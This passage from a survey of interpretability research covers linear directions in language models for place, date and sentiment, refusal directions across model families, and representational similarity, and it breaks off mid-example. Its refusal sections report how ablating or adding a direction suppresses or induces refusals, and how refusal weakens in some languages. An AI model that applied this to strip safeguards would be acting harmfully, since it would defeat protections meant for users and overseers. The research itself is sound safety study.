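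The table gives R² on names that were not in the probes' training data. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, could have found a nonlinear encoding that a linear probe would miss.

| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear | 7B, nonlinear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
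| New York places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes never beat the linear ones by more than about 0.02 and often did worse. Accuracy was lowest for New York, probably because most of its schools, bridges and housing blocks are obscure. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the coordinates or date made little difference, whereas the truth directions in Llama-3.1 changed a lot with the prompt. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

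Gurnee and Tegmark also probed models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, EleutherAI's family of research models, and found that they did much worse than Llama-2. They suspect the cause is training data, since Llama-2 trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Barenholtz (2026) reran part of the experiment in *World Properties without World Models*. Linear probes also worked on Pythia-2.8B, but less well than on Llama-2-7B, with an R² of 0.74 versus 0.87 for world coordinates and 0.70 versus 0.78 for year of death.

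### Countries or coordinates?

A high R² on world places does not require the model to represent latitude at all. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country and nothing finer. A probe could then weight each country's feature by that country's average latitude:

predicted latitude = Σ L_c · m_c

where L_c is the average latitude of country c, and m_c is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. Paris and Marseille would both land in the middle of France, which is close enough for a good score on a map of the world. The geography would be in the probe, which learned it from the labels, and the model would contain only a list of countries.

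Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by removing one country at a time from the probe's training data. If the model had only country features, the probe would have no weight for the missing country and would place its cities more or less at random. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. To score a place, they counted the share of all places whose predicted positions were nearer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random placement gives 0.5, and lower is better. These are the averages for the 70B model:

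| Held-out block | Block in training data | Block held out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (songs, films, books) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The results for dates hardly changed. For countries the error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5, and for boroughs it came close to random. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the held-out countries, the predicted locations were in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features while the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They also concede that a hierarchy of overlapping labels, such as "Scandinavian" or "medieval", could produce the same result without any coordinates.

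Barenholtz's analysis makes the labels look more important. A predictor given only each place's true country, which guesses that country's average coordinates, reaches an R² of 0.96 to 0.97. This beats Llama-2-7B's probe, so R² on this dataset says almost nothing about whether a model can order places within a country. Measured directly, the correlation between predicted and true latitude in Llama-2-7B was 0.80 within continents but only 0.35 within countries. Within centuries, the correlation for year of death was 0.12. (Word statistics alone can support much of this coarse sorting.)

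Barenholtz also held out whole continents. R² for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. A probe trained without any places in the Americas typically misplaced them by about 150 degrees of longitude. Barenholtz also divided historical figures into five long periods and held out one at a time, and R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19. This is a harsher test than removing one century, because the probe has to extrapolate past the ends of its data or across a gap of several hundred years. But a truly linear encoding of longitude would pass such a test, since a line fitted to the eastern half of the world extends to the western half.

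However, the activations also contain geographic information finer than country. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear map could predict from the country labels and fitted a new probe to what remained. Its overall R² was about zero, as expected, but its correlations with latitude and longitude within countries were 0.55 and 0.53, higher than before the removal. Llama-2-7B therefore seems to encode a place's country strongly, along with some local geography, and the single global probe picked up only part of that local geography. These results fit Gurnee and Tegmark's guess that the structure is a mesh with several levels of detail better than they fit one axis for latitude and one for longitude.

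Dates may not lie on one straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) revisits the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama-2-7B, and looks for any smooth function of the date that a linear readout can predict, not only the date itself. It finds several such functions at layer 16, which together trace a curve. A linear probe for the date can still work well if the curve runs broadly in one direction.

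### Whether models use these directions

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama-2 uses the information their probes read by searching for single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that takes one weighted sum of the residual stream as input and writes its output along one direction. They found some neurons that tracked location or date. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They prompted the model with the title and creator of each of three famous works (a song, a film and a book), followed by "was written in 19", and fixed this neuron's activation at a series of values. For all three works, changing the value could change the decade the model predicted.

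They also set individual neurons to zero while running the model on Wikipedia text. Zeroing one space neuron worsened the model's predictions most on climate classifications. Zeroing another worsened them most on phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". These examples come from the ten most affected contexts for each neuron, so they indicate what the neuron can affect but not how often it matters.

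Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), use their encoding of location. They fitted probes that predicted a city's coordinates from activations, then adjusted the activations to move the predicted position closer to the city's real position or further from it. Moving it closer made the model better at predicting the city's country as the next word, and helped a separate classifier that identified the country from the last layer. Moving it further away made both worse.

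This is evidence that the later layers use the information the probe decodes. It is weaker evidence for a map, because coordinates nearly determine the country. An edit that moves Lyon towards its true position may just make its activation more like those of other French cities. Two other results suggest a less regular geometry than Llama-2's. Nonlinear probes consistently outperform linear ones, especially in GPT-Neo. Chen and colleagues also found only a weak average rank correlation, about 0.2, between countries' distances in the model and their distances on the globe.

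### Editing a birth year in Llama, Mistral and Falcon

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) comes closest to a replication across families. It studied Llama-2 (7B and 13B), Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B, and six properties: birth year, death year, latitude, longitude, population and elevation. For each property, Heinzerling and Inui took 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They then used partial least squares to find the few directions along which the model's activations vary most closely with its own answers, right or wrong, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had used the true values.

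Seven directions predicted Llama-2-13B's birth-year answers with an R² of 0.91. The best R² was 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and 0.75 for Falcon 7B. Across the models, two to six dimensions were generally enough to reach 95% of the best attainable R². Elevation had the lowest R², at 0.43 in Llama-2-13B.

Heinzerling and Inui next edited the activations along one direction at a time. Llama-2-13B correctly gave Popper's year of birth as 1902. Adding increasing amounts of one of the birth-year directions moved the answer to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012, while subtracting it moved the answer to 1882 and then 1880. They measured how regular the effect was with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger edit always gives a later year. Across 100 people whose data had not been used to find the directions, the correlation averaged 0.84 for birth year but only 0.55 for longitude. They found directions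 with graded effects on the output for every property in every model, including Mistral and Falcon.

The edits also changed answers to unrelated questions. In Llama-2-13B, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the property being edited and 0.58 for the others. In Llama-2-7B the two values were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Some of this overlap is expected, since people born later also die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model may use a shared set of directions for "larger number" whatever the quantity. The truth directions raised a similar problem, since they may only have made Qwen and Gemma more likely to answer Yes. To show that a direction is specific to birth years, an experiment also has to check that edits along it don't change the model's answers about unrelated quantities, such as the heights of mountains.

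### Little direct evidence from newer models

Few researchers have repeated the map experiment in Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen, and the evidence for these families mostly concerns years. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports linear probes on how ten models represent years, using three measures of the distance between two years, based on their logarithms, their distances from a reference year, and the number of characters that differ. In the Llama models, the reference-year measure was at first weaker than the logarithmic one but matched it in later layers, and both remained readable. In the Qwen models, the logarithmic measure became much weaker as the reference-year measure emerged. Linear probes therefore found different structure in the two families, though the experiment tested years as numbers rather than the dates of historical events.

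*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) mainly studies Gemma 2 2B, but also reports findings for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is trained to replace part of a layer, and it splits that part's computation into many separate features that researchers can label. Between layers 4 and 7 of Gemma, some features responded to any four-digit year or to years beginning with 20, and one in layer 7 responded to language about the coronavirus pandemic. This is good evidence that Gemma represents time, but separate features for particular periods and events are closer to a set of labels than to dates ordered along one line.

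For places, *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Gurnee and Tegmark's method, but it applies nonlinear probes to models tuned to predict locations, so high accuracy would not show that an ordinary Qwen or Gemma model encodes coordinates linearly.

### One sentiment direction, found five ways

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a linear representation of sentiment, as Gurnee and Tegmark had for place. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which are not in the four main families. Their training texts followed the template "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it", with the adjective and verb either both positive or both negative.

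Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. They took the difference in means, fitted a logistic regression, took the direction of greatest variation, and sorted the activations into two clusters without labels and took the direction between their centres. The fifth method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping values along it between a positive and a negative review reverses the model's prediction as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy estimates of a single direction. The five directions agree closely, but all five methods used the same few dozen adjectives, and any quirk of that list would have biased all five directions in the same way.

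Tests on other text are therefore more informative. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of positive and negative phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from real film reviews, and swapped only the part of the activation along the sentiment direction in one layer of Pythia-1.4B. With the direction found by distributed alignment search, this reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases. The other four directions reversed it in 12 to 17% of cases, and a random direction in under 1%. Methods that found similar directions in GPT-2 small's first layer thus found directions with very different effects here, although the comparison spans two models and different layers.

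The ablation experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Treebank examples that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. The remaining 12 points must come from something else, perhaps other sentiment directions that the method missed.

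Much of the sentiment information was at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas. Removing the direction only at commas caused an 18-point drop, nearly half of the full effect. Tigges and colleagues tested this further with short stories in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Changing the activations at the commas ending these clauses affected the answer about as much as changing them at all the words before the commas (37% against 38%). When they put irrelevant sentences between the clause and the question, the model relied more on the full stop. After 22 extra tokens, changing the full stop had 15% more effect than changing the phrase before it.

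Gurnee and Tegmark noticed something similar with dates. Their headline probes improved when they added a full stop after the headline and read the activation there. Anyone comparing two families has to choose a token as well as a layer. If a probe reads the last word in one model and the punctuation mark in another, the results could differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

### What the shared sentiment direction leaves out

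Later work extends the finding to the main families and complicates it. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They had GPT-4o describe 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, with a good and a bad outcome. It wrote each version in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). For each event s and usage u, they took the difference between the positive and negative activations, and averaged these differences to get a shared direction B of length 1:

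Δ = h(positive) − h(negative)

R = Δ − (Δ·B)B

The residual R is one difference minus its component along B. On new events, the average difference across tones, or across audiences, had a cosine of 0.95 to 0.98 with B in all three models. So each model has a sentiment direction that persists when the tone or audience changes. This is evidence that such a direction recurs in all three models, but not that the directions align between models.

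For a single pair of texts, however, B accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference, and removing B left 83 to 91% of the length. The two results are compatible. If Δ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with B, then B accounts for 0.5² = 25% of the squared length, and removing it leaves √0.75 = 0.87 of the length. Averaging over many events cancels what is specific to each event and leaves B.

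A clear notice and a confusing notice differ in more than sentiment, and all of that difference goes into R, so this result does not show that most of sentiment lies outside the shared direction. R is also partly organised. Du, Shi and colleagues could identify the tone or audience from it 5 to 36 percentage points more often than with shuffled labels. Three dimensions per model and layer captured much of this structure. Removing them reduced the measures of tone to 46–54% of their original values and those of audience to 54–64%, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

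They tested steering only in Llama. They took directions for each tone, removed any component along B, and added them at layer 20 while the model wrote in a different tone. GPT-4o judged the result closer to the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons with four controls, including a random direction and the opposite tone. The text kept the requested good or bad outcome in 150 of 152 cases. A tone direction can therefore change tone with little effect on sentiment, at least in short texts of the kind GPT-4o writes.

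Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied how sentiment relates to emotions in Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used labelled comments to compute directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, each the average activation for one emotion minus the average for the other seven. These eight directions span at most seven dimensions. An ordinary positive-minus-negative sentiment direction had 41 to 67% of its squared length inside that space, depending on the model and dataset, compared with about 1% or less for seven random dimensions. Sentiment and emotion therefore overlap heavily in these Qwen models, but neither contains the other.

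Khan and colleagues averaged the vectors for the four pleasant emotions, subtracted the average for the four unpleasant ones, and compared the result with the sentiment direction. The cosine was only 0.04 to 0.23 at first, but it rose to 0.55 to 0.72 after they removed a single pattern that accounted for more than 99% of the variation among neutral texts at the layers they used. Steering along the cleaned direction also changed the model's sentiment judgements more than steering along any of 50 random directions, which was not true of the uncleaned direction. One dominant pattern unrelated to a concept can therefore hide a strong resemblance between two vectors, even within one model, where they share the same coordinates.

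Removing the whole emotion space from the 3B model reduced its accuracy on tweet sentiment from 87.5% to 77.8%, and the 0.5B model lost about as much. Most of the loss was due to the size of the change, since the emotion space contains far more of the activation than a random seven-dimensional space does. When Khan and colleagues scaled the emotion removal down to match random removal, it reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than random removal in the 0.5B model and 1.1 points more in the 3B model. On film reviews the difference was about 0.6 points in each model, too small to distinguish from chance after correcting for the number of tests. Tigges and colleagues had reported a much larger effect in Pythia, but they chose a direction for its effect on the output and removed it from every layer, while Khan and colleagues intervened in one layer.

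### Scales, labels and the number of families

The table compares the evidence for the four main families. "Read" means that a linear method recovered the concept from activations, and "changed" means that an edit along a direction altered the model's output accordingly. The entries for sentiment include Sadeghi and Becker's probing and steering experiments in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma.

| Concept | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
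|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Read and changed | Read and changed | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence |
| Date | Read and changed | Read and changed | Features for years and events | Distances between years read |
| Sentiment | Read and changed | Read | Read and changed | Read and changed |

Sentiment has the broadest support, with evidence from two further families, GPT-2 and Pythia. It is also the easiest of the three to find because it can be treated as binary. Any two groups of texts with different average activations have a difference in means, so a sentiment direction only has to separate the groups and keep separating them on new text. A direction for place or date must also reproduce order and scale. In Llama-2, the directions do this between countries and between centuries, but mostly not within them.

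Sentiment might fail a comparable test. Researchers mostly score it as positive or negative, and seldom test whether a direction puts "good" halfway between "acceptable" and "superb". Tigges and colleagues had GPT-4 label ordinary words in context along their sentiment direction. The two ends were clearly positive and negative, but neutral words filled a wide middle, with no gradual shift between the ends. An AUROC of 0.97 on sentiment is therefore not directly comparable to an R² of 0.88 on latitude, because separating positive from negative is easier than predicting a position on a scale.

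## Is refusal a single direction in every family?

Researchers have found a direction that controls refusal in every family they have examined carefully. But most models have more than one such direction, and some of what researchers have called refusal may be the recognition of harm. Refusal is something a model does, whereas sentiment, place and date are properties of the text it reads. Developers also train models to refuse, so two families could have similar refusal directions because they had similar safety training.

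### Thirteen models, thirteen directions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and 01.AI's Yi family. For each model, they computed a direction by taking the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed their refusal of harmful ones.

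This is strong evidence of recurrence but not of alignment, because Arditi and colleagues extracted and tested each vector within a single model. As with models A and B in the earlier example, each vector could work in its own model regardless of how it relates to the other 12. Testing whether a refusal direction from one model works in another requires a separate experiment.

None of the 13 models was from the Mistral family. Du and colleagues included Mistral-7B in their comparison of base and tuned models, but some Mistral models seldom refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. With so few refusals, it is harder to tell whether a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts is related to refusal.

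### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are harmless but incomplete, or that ask for something they cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, collected 11 sets of prompts for different kinds of refusal, including one of benign prompts that models wrongly refuse. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

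They then steered each model along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. The table gives the percentages of harmful and benign prompts refused after steering, for six of the directions.

| Direction taken from | Gemma, harmful / benign | Llama, harmful / benign | Qwen, harmful / benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
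| Benign prompts wrongly refused | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together whichever direction Joad and colleagues used, so no direction made the model more selective about what it refused. At these steering strengths the models refused almost everything, so differences between directions would be hard to see, but weaker steering gave a similar trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones. The exception was the direction from incomplete requests, which did not have this effect in Qwen.

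The directions did change *how* the models refused. Steering along the direction from requests that treat the model as human made the models stress that they are not people, while steering along the direction from incomplete requests made them briefly express confusion. Removing the safety direction still left about 30 to 50% of the refusals of incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. The safety direction is therefore not the only source of refusals, even if adding it is enough to cause them.

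To explain why different directions had such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. In Gemma and Llama, they found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few. We can write the direction for refusals of kind i as

r_i = c + s_i

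where c is the common part and s_i is the specific part. If all these parts are at right angles and c is as long as each s_i, any two directions have a cosine of 0.5, yet adding any of them moves the activation equally far along c.

The cosines alone are weak evidence for a common part, though. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts, so each of those is the average for one kind of refusal minus roughly the same benign average. Suppose the averages for hate speech, incomplete requests and benign prompts were equally far apart, forming an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign average to the other two would be 60 degrees apart, giving a cosine of 0.5, even though the two kinds of refusal would be no closer to each other than to benign prompts.

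Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own controls. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same form, such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" In one prompt the target does not exist, so the model should say it doesn't know. In another the target is real but sensitive, so the model should decline on safety grounds. The other two prompts are answerable versions of these. They computed one direction for each kind of refusal in instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and in copies they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

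At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79 in all six models. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them. This adds no further evidence, because for two unit vectors with cosine k, that component is always √((1 + k)/2).

A probe fitted to safety refusals and their controls was 80 to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, but a probe fitted to the knowledge prompts was only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety prompts. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the part that the two kinds of refusal share. The gap may also exist because the knowledge prompts were easier to tell apart. Probes fitted to and tested on knowledge prompts were about 95% accurate, compared with 82 to 86% for safety prompts. The knowledge probe may have relied on cues, such as invented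 names, that don't help classify safety prompts.

The two kinds differed most clearly in the last layers, where the common direction promoted words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. Steering with either direction caused large increases in refusal in the retrained Llama model, moderate increases in Qwen and smaller ones in Gemma.

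### Cones of refusal directions

Even a single kind of refusal has several directions that control it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by optimisation in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, much as Yu and colleagues did for truth. They looked for perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N such that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below 0

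also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Negative weights are not allowed because reversing a direction would tend to reverse its effect.

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model tested. The weakest mixtures of these directions became less effective as dimensions were added, and among the Qwen models the decline was faster in smaller ones. Larger models may have room for more refusal directions because their activations have more coordinates, with 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B and 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

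Perpendicular directions do not necessarily act independently. Suppose a later layer copies the activation's component along b₁ onto b₂. Removing b₁ in the early layers would then also reduce the component along b₂ in the later ones. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interference between perpendicular refusal directions, so they set a stricter test: removing either direction must not change how strongly the activations point along the other at any layer. They still found several directions that roughly passed this test and affected refusal, though each new one tended to have a weaker effect than the last.

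This is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' experiments, which show that one direction is enough to control refusal of harmful requests, but it is evidence that this direction is not the only one. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. An optimiser could also find directions that a model never uses in practice, but Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changing only the prompt could move activations along at least one of their directions.

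Model families are harder to compare when each model has many possible refusal directions. If two models have equivalent five-dimensional cones, researchers could pick a different vector from each and wrongly conclude that the models differ.

### Fourteen languages

The refusal direction varies less with language than with the reason for refusing. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models, intervening on a direction found with English prompts changed refusal in all the other languages. Directions found with German, Chinese or Thai prompts had similar effects in the three models tested, and the directions from different languages were roughly parallel. Like the experiments on the 13 chat models, each of these experiments stayed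 within a single model, so "universal" means across languages, not that model families share a vector.

The models refused less reliably in some languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.6% and 74.0%, and Gemma-2-9B with 0.4% and 56.6%. Wang and colleagues found that activations on harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated outside English. The models may therefore have a usable refusal direction in these languages but not represent harm distinctly enough to activate it.

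### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues' method cannot separate a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. Tuned models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two groups reflects both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

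*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by studying models' mistakes, which include accepting harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones, such as questions that merely sound dangerous. It examines the activations of tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B models at two tokens: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last of the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. Harmful instructions that the models wrongly accepted mostly resembled other harmful instructions at the first token and accepted instructions at the second. Harmless instructions that they wrongly refused mostly resembled other harmless instructions at the first token and refused instructions at the second.

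Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first token and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama-2, the cosine between them averaged about 0.1. For comparison, activations on refused instructions had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those on accepted instructions −0.14. Steering Llama-3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering it along the refusal direction up to 100%. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

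Both directions can cause refusals, so these results do not establish that they have different meanings. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model after each instruction whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmless instruction is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. A direction for harm should change this answer to "Certainly", while a direction for refusing should keep it at "No". Both predictions held in Qwen2, and Zhao and colleagues report similar results in the other models. The experiments on cones of truth directions had no such control.

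The separation is less clean for individual prompts. Zhao and colleagues classified an instruction as harmful if its activations at the first token were closer, on average across layers, to those of harmful instructions than to those of harmless ones. This rule correctly labelled 79 to 100% of the harmless instructions that the models had refused. It also correctly labelled 94% of the harmful instructions that Llama-2 had accepted, but only 59% of those accepted by Llama-3 and 55% of those accepted by Qwen2. The models may therefore accept some harmful instructions because they do not represent those instructions as harmful.

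The distinction between harm and refusal also appears outside the four main families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, even though the harm direction separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. The harm direction lay mostly outside the model's directions for moral concepts in GPT-OSS, but overlapped with them moderately in OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. So two families can both separate harm from refusal but relate harm to other concepts differently.

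### What base models contain before safety training

If refusal directions come entirely from safety training, their recurrence across model families is weak evidence about pretraining, because developers use similar training methods and examples. If base models already have these directions, the recurrence needs another explanation.

The evidence that base models recognise harm is fairly good. Arditi and colleagues found that in four base models, the direction taken from the corresponding chat model was already expressed. Because that direction mixes harm with refusal, this may show only that base models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests whether models recognise harm more directly, using harmful and benign prompts with similar wording. A probe on surface features barely beat guessing on these prompts (AUROC 0.54).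 But harm was linearly readable in five base models that use Mamba, an alternative to the transformer (AUROC 0.89 to 0.99), and in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC 1.00).

Base models also refuse some requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted replies that began with phrases such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and their tuned versions refused 90%, while both groups refused 3% of harmless ones. In Gemma and Qwen, adding the tuned model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more, and removing the direction largely stopped it refusing. Kissane and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened a mechanism these two base models already had.

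A base model's pretraining data can include instruction data and text written by other models. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their pretraining data may contain its refusals. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Alibaba had added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models to the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5. If several families learned from ChatGPT's replies, a refusal direction would appear in each of them before any safety tuning because they shared a source of text, not because it is a natural way to represent refusal.

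LLaMA 1 is the best check on this because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but often in short, blunt replies, unlike the long moral explanations of its tuned version, Vicuna. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", replies saying that the model does not understand the request or cannot help. Vicuna's direction also made the base model refuse more, but removing a refusal direction from the base model did not stop it refusing. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model in general, which could also explain the difference. A commenter reported that Pythia-12B, trained on an older public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals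 were also incompetent. Some refusals may therefore come from predicting what an assistant would say, and the wording of the prompt affects how many a researcher observes.

Du and colleagues found that refusal directions from tuned models worked in base models, but that directions from base models had limited effect in tuned ones, as in the earlier Llama example. This suggests that tuning does more than strengthen what the base model already has. Perhaps harmful and harmless prompts differ in a base model mainly in their harmfulness, while tuning adds a more direct signal to refuse. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction in Llama-2 and Qwen2. It would also mean that pretraining explains much of why harm directions recur across families, while similar safety training explains more of why refusal directions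 do. To test this, researchers would need to train base models on text free of chatbot replies and compare their refusal directions before and after the same safety tuning.

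## How alike are whole representations across families?

Separately trained language models arrange texts in broadly similar ways, but how similar they look depends on the measure, the layer and the texts. The earlier sections compared models one concept at a time, but researchers can also compare whole representations by checking which texts each model places close together or far apart. If LLaMA and Gemma arranged all texts identically apart from a rotation, every concept direction in one would have an exact counterpart in the other, including directions nobody has looked for.

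### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives or kinds of input differ. In their view, pictures and text are two projections of the same underlying world, so a model that learns enough from either will recover the same structure. They expect the convergence to increase as models grow and train on more data and tasks.

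They first compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had representations more like one another's. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and checked whether images that were close together in a vision model had captions that were close together in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. Language models that more closely matched one vision model, DINOv2, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

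None of this directly compares LLaMA with Gemma. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues used.

### Two measures, worked on four texts

Suppose two models, E and F, read four reviews and produce these activations:

| Review | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
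| Film, positive | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Film, negative | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Restaurant, positive | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Restaurant, negative | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

The first coordinate depends on topic and the second on sentiment. Topic makes the larger difference in E, and sentiment does in F.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two tables of similarities. For each model, subtract the average activation from every activation, then multiply each pair of texts together to get a table with entries K_ij = x_i·x_j. If L is the same table for the other model, then

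CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

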